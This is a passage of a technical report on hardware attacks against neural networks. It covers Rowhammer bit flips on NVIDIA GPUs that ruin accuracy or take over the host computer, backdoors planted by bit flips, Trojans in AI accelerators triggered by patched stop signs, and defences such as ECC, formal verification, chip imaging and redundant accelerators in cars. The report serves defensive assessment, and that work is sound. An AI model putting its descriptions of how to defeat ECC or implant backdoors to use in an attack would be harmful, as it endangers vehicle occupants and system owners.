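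Weights rounded to 8 bits are safer. If the 256 permitted values range from about −0.5 to 0.5, flipping even the highest bit changes a weight by only about 0.5.

### The attacks of 2019 and 2020

In 2019, Hong and colleagues simulated such flips in *Terminal Brain Damage*. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, one well-placed flip could reduce a network's accuracy by up to 99%, and almost half of the weights were vulnerable. In the same year, Rakin, He and Fan published the Bit-Flip Attack, which searches for damaging bits to flip. At each step, it picks the bit whose flip most increases the network's errors on a set of test data, so the attacker needs the weights and some test data.

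DeepHammer (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) carried out such an attack with real Rowhammer flips. Getting each chosen bit into a memory cell that could flip was difficult, because such cells are rare and their positions are fixed. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) calculates the odds for very resistant memory, in which one bit in 100 million can flip. An attacker who had searched a gigabyte of it would have about a 0.26% chance of being able to flip one particular bit.

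Later attacks also use bit flips to plant backdoors. A 2025 paper by Li, Meng and colleagues is subtitled *One Bit Flip Is Sufficient for Backdooring DNNs* (deep neural networks).

### From wrecked accuracy to control of the machine

Most networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), but until 2025 nobody had shown Rowhammer flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto did so on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found eight bits that would flip, spread across four memory banks (blocks of rows that work independently).

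GPUHammer tested four of the flips on five networks that classify ImageNet photographs, with original accuracies from 56.66% to 80.26%. Each attempt placed a different weight where the flip would occur, and the paper reports the worst result of 50 attempts, which took about half an hour. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit and cut accuracy to 0.12% or less, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The other two hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

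GPUHammer works only if the attacker's program shares the GPU with the victim's and the GPU's error correction is off. It also degrades the model's output in general, not just on inputs the attacker chooses. A car that suddenly misread every sign would be dangerous, but its software could detect that failure far more easily than a backdoor that affects only stop signs.

Three attacks published in 2026 target page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory and keep programs out of one another's data. A bit flip in the right entry gives the attacker's program access to someone else's memory, and from there it can take over the rest of the memory.

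In one attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) altered a single branch in the code of cuBLAS, an NVIDIA mathematics library, while the code was in GPU memory. The accuracy of models that used the library fell from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights hadn't changed, so checking them would not have revealed the attack. An attacker with this much access could presumably also write a complete backdoor into a running model.

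The other two attacks are *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, and *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues. Both can give an attacker control of the whole computer, but only if its IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is a hardware filter that limits which parts of main memory a graphics card can reach. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in the computer's start-up settings. GPUBreach gets past an active IOMMU by corrupting data that the graphics driver trusts.

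*New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that most of 25 tested cards with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory, were vulnerable. Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported a real attack at that time.

The fifth attack, GPUThor, also overcame error correction. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the flip counts below for the RTX A6000 with error correction off.

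| Attack | Flips per bank | What the attacker achieved | Computer takeover with IOMMU on | Takeover with error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | Ruined accuracy | No takeover | No takeover |
| GeForge | 2.2 | Control of the computer | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Control of the computer | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | Control of the computer | No | No |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | Control of the computer | Yes | Yes |

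### What error correction can and cannot repair

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. ECC stores check bits alongside the data. On the A6000, it takes 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, according to Lin and colleagues. Many users leave it off for these reasons, and the GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

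Suppose, for example, that a memory word has four data bits, a, b, c and d. Each of three check bits records whether one group of these bits has an odd or even number of 1s. Group 1 contains a, b and d, group 2 contains a, c and d, and group 3 contains b, c and d. A fourth check bit does the same for the whole word, including the other check bits. When a program reads the word, a circuit recalculates all four check bits and compares them with the stored ones.

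| Data bits that flip | Groups that no longer match | Whole word | Response of the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 and 3 | Doesn't match | Flips b back | Correct data |
| b and c | 1 and 2 | Matches | Reports an error it can't repair | The program stops |
| b, c and d | 3 | Doesn't match | "Repairs" the check bit of group 3 | Three wrong bits and no warning |

Only b belongs to groups 1 and 3 but not 2, so the circuit can locate a single flip. With two flips, the check on the whole word passes but some group checks fail, so the circuit can detect the error but not locate it. Three flips can look the same as one flip somewhere else. Engineers call this a single-error correction, double-error detection code.

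NVIDIA hasn't published the error-correcting code that its cards use. Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they caused that one byte of check bits protects each 16-byte word. That is slightly too few bits to correct any single flip and detect any double flip. Eight check bits can produce 256 patterns of matches and mismatches, and at most 128 of these can stand for single flips if the circuit is to tell them apart from double flips. But a word and its check byte contain 136 bits, any of which could flip. So either NVIDIA's code works differently or some double flips escape detection.

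### Why more flips defeat the correction

GPUThor causes far more flips than the earlier attacks because more of its hammering is directed at the rows next to its target and less at decoys. Lin and colleagues tested four banks on each of four NVIDIA workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, for 24 hours per bank. With ECC off, they estimated between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte by scaling up the results from those banks.

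According to its abstract, GPUThor causes 500 to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks. The higher figure comes from comparing GPUThor on the most vulnerable card, the A5000, with GPUHammer on an A6000. When the researchers ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor caused 143 to 2,602 times more flips. The increase was greater for double flips than for single ones.

If n flips fall at random on N words, about n²/2N pairs of flips will share a word. The four A5000 banks contain about 16.8 million 16-byte words and had 94,389 flips, which gives about 266 double flips. Lin and colleagues observed 306. The author calculated the estimates in the table, assuming that the flips are spread evenly.

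| Card | Flips in four banks | Estimated double flips | Observed double flips | Observed triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 | 0 |
| Total | 188,584 | 335 | 387 | 2 |

The estimates are slightly low, partly because some banks are more prone to flips than others. One A5000 bank had 31,797 flips, and accounting for that bank alone raises the estimate for the card to at least 276. But the simple formula is close enough to show that double flips occur mostly by chance and that their number grows with the square of the flip rate.

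GPUHammer caused 658 flips in the same A5000 test, for which the formula predicts about 0.01 double flips, so enabling ECC was good advice in 2025. A year later, an attack on the same hardware caused 143 times as many flips, for which the formula predicts about 20,000 times as many double flips.

### Attacks with error correction switched on

The 387 double flips and two triple flips occurred with ECC off, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that they occurred with ECC on. Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on their own A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them enable it. On the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC could not correct and one triple flip that it corrected wrongly without a warning.

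That is about one unrepairable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the card until somebody resets the card. If a reset takes 18 minutes, a typical time for cloud computers, the card is out of use for about 5.5 hours a day. After the ninth such error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to reach, the card marks itself as defective.

The researchers also took control of the host computer with ECC on, in two ways. A triple flip raises no alarm, so the attack proceeds as if ECC were off, and it works even with the IOMMU on. A double flip does raise an alarm, but the card keeps running for about ten milliseconds before it stops the attacker's program, which is long enough for a takeover if the IOMMU is off. Both attacks first require about four days to find suitable flips, whereas the whole attack takes about a minute with ECC off.

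The evidence for silent corruption is thin, since it depends on one triple flip on one card. The evidence for loss of service is much stronger. In a car, though, loss of service may be less dangerous than silent corruption, because a driving computer can slow down or stop when a memory fault is reported but cannot respond to an undetected wrong weight.

GPUThor caused no flips on several other NVIDIA cards, including the A10 and L4 data-centre cards and the newer generation of the same workstation range. The researchers had tuned the attack to the four vulnerable cards, so this doesn't prove the others are immune.

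### NVIDIA's notice of August 2026

OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, summarises new guidance that NVIDIA published on 21 August 2026. NVIDIA advises customers to keep ECC on, check that the IOMMU is on and working, and review who shares each card. It also advises them to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and to use data-centre products where they need higher assurance. OSG warns that ECC is not a complete defence and that a driver update won't fix the problem.

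The advice on monitoring is sound because the attack causes many errors that ECC corrects and counts. On the A6000, there were about a thousand single flips for every double flip. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, and a triple flip doesn't trigger the mechanism that takes damaged rows out of use. An operator should therefore treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as a possible attack and not wait for the first crash.

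A lasting solution requires new hardware. CyberInsider (2026) lists stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row opens. Sims reports that the GDDR6 standard already includes one of the newer protections, but this doesn't help owners of cards without it.

### Protecting the weights themselves

Storing weights as 8-bit numbers gives some protection against bit flips without a separate defence, since no single flip can change a weight by more than 128 steps. Abumandour and colleagues found that this protection doesn't extend to biases, the constants that neurons add, which networks with 8-bit weights usually store as 32-bit numbers. Flipping one of the highest bits of a bias can change it by hundreds of millions of steps or more.

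In six image and sound networks, one of which detects whether a person is in the picture, the squared change in class scores was 65 to 12,000 times larger for a random bit flip in a typical group of biases than for one in a typical group of weights. For ResNet-18, the median loss of accuracy from one flip was 75 percentage points in the 32-bit values and zero in the 8-bit values.

An attacker who targets the biases doesn't need to know the weights or hit an exact bit. With ideal placement, the attack reduced all ten networks in the study, including four language models, to guessing in at least 81.5% of attempts. The median number of flips in a successful attempt was never above 24. On a real computer with an Intel processor, the attack cut a ResNet-50's median accuracy from 96% to 21%. Further training doesn't remove the weakness, because the biases remain 32-bit numbers.

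This attack also shows the limits of several proposed defences. Range restriction, which caps unusually large activations, made no difference because 8-bit arithmetic already caps them at nearly the same level. DeepDyve, which uses a second network to check the first, flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but couldn't restore the right answers. That may be enough for a car that can stop safely, though running the second network takes extra computation. Another proposed defence is to add decoy neurons that look like attractive targets and monitor them for changes. Decoys would probably fail against this attack, since the attacker doesn't search for the most damaging bits.

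Checksums look more promising. The software calculates a short number from each block of weights and biases, and recalculates it while the device is in use. A ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million weights, so checking them all every second means reading about 24 megabytes, a small load for memory that can move many gigabytes a second. At 30 frames a second, a flipped bit could still affect up to 30 frames before the next check. Checksums of the weights would also miss GPUBreach's altered code, and an attacker who controls the whole computer can switch them off.

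Obfuscation, or hiding where data is in memory, is now a less useful defense. Lin and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the graphics driver could rearrange memory at random on each run, with some loss of speed, so that the attacker would have to map it again every time. That mapping took 90 minutes on the A6000 with GPUHammer, but takes half a minute with GPUThor.

Protecting only the biases might add less overhead. In the six networks, 8-bit values take up 90.3% to 99.8% of the stored bits. Keeping three copies of everything else and using the majority value would make the model 0.4% to about 19% larger. The copies would have to be in separate parts of memory, so that an attack on one row couldn't change two of them.

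### How far this reaches cars and cameras

None of these experiments used a car's computer or a security camera. Such devices often use LPDDR memory rather than GDDR6, but that doesn't guarantee safety. A bit in LPDDR4 flipped after 4,800 openings, well below the 12,300 to 15,800 that Lin and colleagues measured on the four workstation cards. In 2018, Frigo and colleagues used the graphics processor built into a mobile device to flip bits in its LPDDR3 memory. NVIDIA's August guidance also covers its systems-on-chip, the kind of combined processor found in cars, though this doesn't mean anyone has attacked one.

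RowPress is a related effect in which the attacker keeps a memory row open for longer instead of opening it more often. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* notes that memory is more vulnerable to RowPress at higher temperatures. Tests in an air-conditioned office may therefore understate the risk in a parked car in summer.

The attacker's main problem is getting a program onto the device. A driving computer that runs only the manufacturer's software gives an outsider no obvious way in, and anyone who has taken over that software doesn't need Rowhammer. The danger is greater where a less trusted program shares memory with the neural network, for example if a car runs downloaded apps and its sign recogniser on one computer. Some security cameras also allow owners to install apps. An assessor should find out which programs share memory chips with the network and who can install or change them.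 Rowhammer breaks ordinary software barriers between programs, but separate memory chips would block this route. ECC that meets a safety standard's target for random faults may not be enough, because an attacker's flips are not random.

Development workstations are a more immediate concern, because they may contain the same cards that GPUThor attacked. A malicious program could take control of such a workstation and alter a model before the developer signs it. The car would then find the signature valid and run the altered weights, even if its own memory were immune to Rowhammer.

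## Checking an accelerator that may have been altered

A car maker that buys an accelerator usually gets a finished chip and a toolchain. It can ask for the circuit design to analyse, test or measure the chip, cut a few samples open, or compare the chip's outputs with another computer's. Most of these methods need an unaltered version of the chip or its design for comparison, which the car maker may not have.

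### Proving rules about the design

Formal verification uses software to prove that a circuit design obeys a stated rule for every possible input, or to find a case that breaks it. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, presented at the chip verification conference DVCon, Chen, Huang and colleagues tried this on a small circuit that recognises handwritten digits.

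Researchers planted five Trojans in an accelerator, each set to activate after a particular sequence of inputs followed by a fixed delay. Four fed wrong data into the convolution layers, and the worst of these cut accuracy from 99.64% to 6.32%. The fifth leaked the weights and left accuracy unchanged. Seven days of simulation with random images never set off the trigger. The researchers then wrote a rule that the convolution circuit may take data only from the memory that holds images and weights, and another that weights may leave the chip only through the convolution circuit. A commercial tool found all five Trojans, in 0.3 seconds on average.

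The result is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues wrote the rules knowing what they had planted. A Trojan that adds a large number to a class score, as HAMLOCK's does, breaks neither rule.

*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect a Trojan without guessing what it does. The method suits accelerators whose output for one input shouldn't depend on earlier inputs. The software gives two copies of the design the same input and lets their histories differ in any way. If a hidden counter has reached its trigger value in one copy but not in the other, the copies behave differently, and the software reports where. The method found all 28 Trojans in a set of encryption circuits, with two false alarms.

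Comparing two copies of the design should also find a picture counter like the one in FINN-Tro. But a Trojan that reacts only to the current picture may activate in both copies at once and cause no difference. The comparison would probably also produce many false alarms on a general-purpose accelerator, which keeps weights and instructions from earlier transfers. Both formal methods need the design's readable source, which suppliers guard closely, and neither can detect a change that a foundry makes later.

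### Testing the chip with chosen inputs

In logic testing, testers feed input patterns to the finished chip and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Attackers build triggers from signals that are rarely active, so testers choose patterns that activate those signals. If a circuit has 1,000 such signals and the trigger requires four particular ones to be active at once, there are about 41 billion possible sets of four, far too many to try.

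Researchers nevertheless claim that their published methods activate between 79.4% and 96.1% of Trojans. Gohil, Guo and colleagues point out in *ATTRITION* (2022) that these methods were tested on Trojans placed at random, whereas a real attacker would choose places where Trojans are hard to detect. They trained a program to choose the trigger signals by trial and error. On average, its Trojans evaded leading logic tests 47 times as often as randomly placed ones, and leading tests based on physical measurements 211 times as often. A buyer who is quoted a detection rate should therefore ask how the test Trojans were chosen.

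### Measuring power, timing and emissions

A Trojan's extra gates draw a little current even while it is dormant, and they can slow the signals they connect to. Testers look for these effects by comparing a chip's power use, signal delays or electromagnetic emissions with those of a clean chip. The delays are tiny fractions of a clock cycle, so a car maker that only times the accelerator's outputs won't notice them.

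The change in power can also be very small. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the altered circuits stayed within 9 milliwatts, or about half a percent, of clean ones that used 1.6 and 2.1 watts. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026) measures how large a change its detector needs. The detector uses a network trained on power readings from clean circuits to predict the next reading, and treats large prediction errors as a sign of a Trojan.

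| Change in power, as a share of the peak | Accuracy for dormant Trojans |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55.7% |
| 2% | 62.5% |
| 3% | 80.2% |
| 4% | 88.3% |
| 5% | 92.2% |

If clean and altered chips were equally common, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the detector is nearly useless at 1%. Even at 5%, it would reject about 78 of every 1,000 clean chips if its errors fell evenly on clean and altered ones. The researchers also simulated the changes by adding random noise to clean readings, and a real Trojan's pattern may be easier or harder to recognise. The detector needs readings from clean chips and a few from altered ones.

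Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, describe a way to detect Trojans without a clean chip for comparison. They record a chip's electromagnetic emissions during many operations and look for a second group of recordings unlike the rest. In one test, an encryption circuit processed 1,000 inputs and its Trojan switched on about halfway through. The recordings formed two clearly separate groups.

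A Trojan that rarely activates would go undetected, because the method discards as noise any group that makes up less than 2% to 5% of the recordings. It also flags the chip only if the estimated share of abnormal recordings is at least 20%. A patched stop sign that appears once in a million pictures is far below both limits.

### Photographing the circuit

The layout is the drawing from which a foundry makes a chip. To compare a chip with its layout, a laboratory grinds the chip down from the back and photographs it with an electron microscope. Software then checks each standard cell, a small ready-made circuit such as an inverter, against the cell the layout shows in that place.

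The best-known test of this is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. One team changed the design files of four chips so that they no longer matched the manufactured silicon, and another team searched for the mismatches. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, with feature sizes from 90 to 28 nanometres. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), by Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, reanalyses the chip images with a new method and reports both the original and new results for replaced cells.

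| Chip generation | Replaced cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method found 21 of the 24 replacements and raised 496 false alarms, each of which somebody would have to check. The new method found all 24. It compares the positions of vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, and on the 65 nm chip it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. (The paper's text reports fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but its table shows fewer on only two.)

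The method detected all 24 replacements, but it can miss a swap between cells that have different functions and identical via patterns. Dorschel and colleagues found such cells, including five pairs in the 28 nm library. Several pairs combine an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, with a buffer, which passes the signal on unchanged. Sharper images alone wouldn't help, because the patterns are the same. In the design of a small processor, swapping two of these cells was enough to give every program full privileges, though nobody manufactured that version.

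The designer can remedy this before manufacture by leaving out the nine cell types in those five pairs. Doing so made the 28 nm design only 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the omitted cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, and driving computers use much finer processes than 28 nm.

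*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a separate exercise at 7 nm that tested ways to prevent Trojan insertion. Four teams totaling 23 designers tried to make layouts hard to tamper with, while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the best layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so a laboratory can image only a sample of the chips meant for use. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) notes that a foundry might alter only part of a batch, so finding no changes in the sample doesn't show that the other chips are unaltered. If the foundry altered one chip in 100, a laboratory that examined 20 at random would have an 18% chance of picking at least one altered chip.

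### When the supplier of the reference is the attacker

Engineers compare a suspect chip with a golden reference, which is a chip or design they trust. The designer's layout can serve as the reference if a foundry added the Trojan. If the designer added it, the layout contains the Trojan too, and a photograph of the chip will match the layout. Comparing chips from the same supplier with one another can also miss a Trojan, because they may all be altered in the same way.

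Warnecke and colleagues raise the same objection to formal verification, since the dishonest supplier may be the one carrying it out. A buyer can avoid this problem by running the proofs itself, but only if it has the design's source code and knows that the chip was made from it. They also discuss protecting the design, either by keeping it secret and vetting everyone who handles it or by publishing it so that outsiders can examine it. Neither approach prevents a foundry from manufacturing a different design.

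| Who alters the chip | What the buyer can still trust | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | The designer's layout | Photographs against the layout |
| Toolchain supplier | The original model | The chip's answers against the model's |
| Accelerator designer | The original model | The chip's answers against the model's |

The last two rows assume that the model is clean. If it is, the buyer doesn't need a clean copy of the chip, because the model determines what the chip should output for each picture.

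### What remote attestation proves

Remote attestation lets a server check which software a distant device has loaded. At start-up, a protected part of the device hashes the software, the model file and, on an FPGA, the configuration file. The server sends a random number, and the device returns it with the hashes, signed with a secret key stored in the chip.

A valid reply proves that something holding the key reported those hashes after receiving the number, so the reply can't be an old recording. Attestation helps find counterfeit chips that lack a key, outdated software and combinations of parts that nobody approved. If the measuring circuit reports accurately, attestation can also reveal an FPGA configuration that somebody replaced in a workshop.

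Attestation doesn't prove that the accelerator's circuits calculate correctly. Like a signature check on the model file, it misses a Trojan in the silicon. The accelerator's supplier may also have installed the key and designed the measuring circuit. Hashes taken at start-up can't reveal bit flips that happen later.

### Replaying pictures on trusted hardware

In a reference execution, the tester runs the same model on the same pictures on separate, trusted hardware and compares the answers. The accelerator uses rounded weights, so Warnecke and colleagues recommend comparing it with the rounded model running in software. The tester should prepare that model with an independent tool, because a compromised toolchain could put the same fault in both versions. A backdoor that is entirely in the model will normally affect both sets of answers too, so the comparison can't replace inspecting the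 model.

The number of pictures needed to reveal the Trojan depends on how often the trigger appears. Suppose a fraction p of the pictures carries the trigger and the altered chip gets all of those wrong. One picture fails to reveal the Trojan with probability 1 − p, so N independent pictures reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Share of pictures with the trigger (p) | Pictures needed for a 95% chance | Time at 30 pictures a second |
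|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 100 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 28 hours |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 3.2 years |
| 0 | No number is enough | Never |

If the attack works on only 78% of triggered pictures, as it did on Warnecke and colleagues' chip, the tester needs about 28% more pictures. Successive frames from one drive also look alike, so three million of them provide less evidence than three million independent pictures.

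The attacker has far more control over p than the tester does. If nobody puts the patch on a sign until the tests are over, p is zero. It is also zero if the Trojan's replacement weights arrive after the sale, or if the trigger is a signal on a pin that nobody has connected.

The formula doesn't cover a trigger that counts pictures or kilometres. Ahmed and colleagues hid one from FINN's own check that fired on the fifth picture. Running five pictures without a reset would have set it off, but an attacker could set the counter to ten million. Replays should therefore run as one long session without resets. Even then, they can't rule out a trigger that fires later in the chip's life, so the comparison has to continue while the car is in use.

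### Two accelerators in one car

Continuous comparison needs a second computer in the car. With diverse redundancy, two accelerators from separate suppliers run the same model on the same images, and a third circuit compares their outputs. An attacker has to alter both accelerators so that they make the same mistake at the same time, or alter the comparison circuit. That circuit can be very simple, so a buyer could have it designed independently and verify it formally.

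Chips from two brands may not be independent, because both suppliers may license the same circuit block, use the same compiler or send their designs to the same foundry. NVIDIA says its vehicle platform has diverse and redundant computing hardware. This helps against accidental failures, but a buyer who gets all the parts from one company isn't protected if that company has altered them.

Some designers use two different models instead. The aviation system in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) accepts a sign only if two dissimilar networks agree on what it is and roughly where it is. It measures agreement on position by dividing the area the networks' two boxes share by the total area they cover. To keep the system available more than 95% of the time, the designers set the minimum ratio at 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can be offset by about half a box width and still pass.

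Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports that it is hard to get the correlation between two networks' errors below 0.5, even with separate training data and designs. If each network is wrong on 1% of pictures, both will be wrong on 0.01% of them if their errors are independent, but on about 0.5% if the correlation is 0.5. Running the same model on both accelerators is better for finding an altered chip, because two unaltered chips will then disagree much less often. Running different models gives some protection against a backdoor in one of them.

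### The cost in power and delay

Adding a second accelerator of the same size roughly doubles the network's power use, and a car that needs both answers before acting has to wait for the slower one. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) notes that high-performance computers in safety-critical systems generally lack a full second accelerator, and suggests a smaller one that calculates less precisely but can still detect large deviations. Reading a stop sign as a right-of-way sign is a large deviation, so the smaller accelerator could work against several of the attacks described earlier.

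The car can also save work by checking only some of the frames. If it picks one frame in ten at random and a patched sign causes wrong answers for 30 frames, it has a 96% chance of checking at least one of them. On average, the first check comes after about a third of a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels nine metres. The car must hide from the accelerator which frames it will check, or a Trojan could stay inactive for those frames.

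Sending saved pictures to a data centre overnight for checking is cheaper still. This could reveal an altered chip before it affects many cars, but not before it affects the first one. With a surveillance camera, it would also send out the faces that local processing was supposed to keep private.

### Honest disagreements

Two unaltered accelerators will sometimes give different outputs because they round differently. Their outputs can match exactly if they use the same whole-number weights and the same rounding rules between layers, since whole numbers give the same total in any order. Accelerators from separate suppliers rarely share both. If their outputs differ on one image in 10,000, then at 30 images a second there would be a false alarm about every five and a half minutes, which is too often for a car to stop each time.

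Comparing the class scores helps to separate rounding from tampering, as in this invented example.

| Case | First accelerator | Second accelerator | Largest difference in a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Stop 5.02, right of way 4.98 | Stop 4.97, right of way 5.01 | 0.05 |
| Altered second accelerator | Stop 9.00, right of way 4.00 | Stop 9.02, right of way 14.01 | 10.01 |

The answers differ in both cases, but an alarm set at 0.5 would sound only in the second. An attacker who knew the limit could add 0.4 to a score without setting off the alarm, though this would change the answer only when the top two scores were already close. The car should treat such near-ties as uncertain even when the accelerators agree. This also gives some protection against models like those of Möller and colleagues, which were altered to produce near-ties.

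### What the car should do when the outputs differ

Two accelerators can reveal a fault but can't show which of them is wrong. A third could identify the faulty one by majority vote, but would use still more power. A slower trusted processor could also identify it, if the result would arrive soon enough for the car to use.

Until then, the car should act on the more cautious answer where there is one. If either accelerator detects a pedestrian, the car should slow down, and if one reads "stop" and the other "right of way", it should prepare to stop. Caution is harder to define on a motorway, where braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash. The attacker may even want the alarm, because a patch that makes the accelerators disagree could bring every passing car to a halt. The response should therefore be gradual:

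- After one small disagreement, the car keeps its previous reading and looks at the next frames.
- If a large disagreement lasts for several frames, it slows down, leaves more room and relies more on its map and other sensors.
- If large disagreements recur, it hands over to an attentive driver or, without one, drives to a safe place and stops.

The last step needs a computer that can steer and brake without the suspect accelerator. NVIDIA is also researching how a car could predict which anomalies require fail-safe behaviour and which it can ignore, though the company describes this as a response to perception failures, not sabotage.

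The car should also save the picture, both sets of scores and the exact software versions. Warnecke and colleagues point out that a comparison can expose a wrong answer without revealing the backdoor or its trigger, so investigators need the original picture to reproduce the fault. They should replay the picture on the same car's accelerator before anybody replaces or resets it, then on other cars with the same chip. If only one car gives the wrong answer, the other cars' chips may still contain the same Trojan but lack the altered weights.

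## Vehicle safety standards

A manufacturer is unlikely to pay for a second accelerator unless a rule or standard gives it a reason to. The main safety standards for car electronics come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers electronics that malfunction. ISO 21448 covers functions that perform inadequately even though nothing has broken, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. The methods in all three are meant for accidents and are poorly suited to a deliberate attack on a model and its chip.

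### Which standard covers a misread stop sign

If a car misclassifies a stop sign as a right-of-way sign, the standard that applies depends on the cause, which investigators may need months to establish.

| Why the car misread the sign | Where the problem belongs |
|---|---|
| Radiation flipped a bit in the weights | ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| A programmer made a mistake in the car's software | ISO 26262 |
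| Low sun washed out the picture | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| A malicious program flipped a bit in the weights | ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard |
| A Trojan in the accelerator reacted to a patch on the sign | ISO/SAE 21434 |

Radiation and a malicious program can cause the same bit error in memory, but different standards cover the two causes, and different departments often handle them.

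ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), applies when a function's specification or performance is inadequate, and it covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. It explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The standard therefore applies if dirt on a sign causes a network without a backdoor to misread it, but not if someone sticks a patch on the sign to trigger a backdoor, even if the two images look much the same.

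Under ISO 21448, engineers search for conditions that make the function fail, correct what they find, and estimate the risk from conditions they haven't found. The estimate depends on test drives being typical of later driving. If a condition never occurred in a million kilometres of testing, it is probably rare on the road too. This reasoning fails when an attacker creates the condition deliberately, for example by using stickers to make it occur at every junction in a street.

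### How ISO 26262 deals with random faults

Work under ISO 26262 starts with a list of hazards, such as driving through a stop sign at speed. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements.

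The standard separates systematic faults from random hardware faults. Systematic faults are mistakes in design or manufacture, which manufacturers counter with reviews, tests and disciplined working methods. Random hardware faults occur in individual parts because of wear or radiation. Their rates can be measured, and the standard's hardware volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018), sets limits on those rates.

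Engineers usually count these failures per billion hours of operation. Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults in an accelerator and c its diagnostic coverage, which is the share of those faults that built-in checks detect or correct. Dangerous faults then get past the checks at a rate of λ(1 − c). The usual target for ASIL D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or 10 per billion hours. An accelerator with 500 dangerous faults per billion hours (an invented figure) would need coverage above 98% to meet that target.

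| Diagnostic coverage | Faults that get past the checks, per billion hours | Below the target of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | No |
| 97% | 15 | No |
| 99% | 5 | Yes |

The target applies to all the hardware behind one safety goal, so the accelerator's failures can account for only part of it. At the target rate, a million cars each driven 300 hours a year would have a total of three dangerous failures a year.

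The checking circuit can fail too. If it fails undetected at a rate μ, the combination of both faults adds about ½λμT to the average failure rate over an operating life of T hours. With μ at 100 per billion hours and T at 10,000 hours, this comes to only 0.25 failures per billion hours. The figure is low because the formula multiplies two small rates, which is valid only if the two faults are independent.

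### What an attacker does to the calculation

The attack usually succeeds once the trigger appears. The altered chip in Warnecke and colleagues' experiment misread 78% of patched stop signs, and HAMLOCK's success rates were higher. A car that passed one patched sign an hour would fail about 0.78 times an hour, which is 78 million times the ASIL D target. Before the patch went up, the car's failure rate from this cause would have been zero. An average of the two rates would not help an assessor, because the attacker decides how many signs get a patch.

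The term for double faults is also invalid if one supplier has altered both the accelerator and its checking circuit. Lockstep, a common form of checking, runs the same program on two identical circuits and compares them at every step. It detects a random fault in one circuit, but it misses a Trojan present in both because they make the same mistake.

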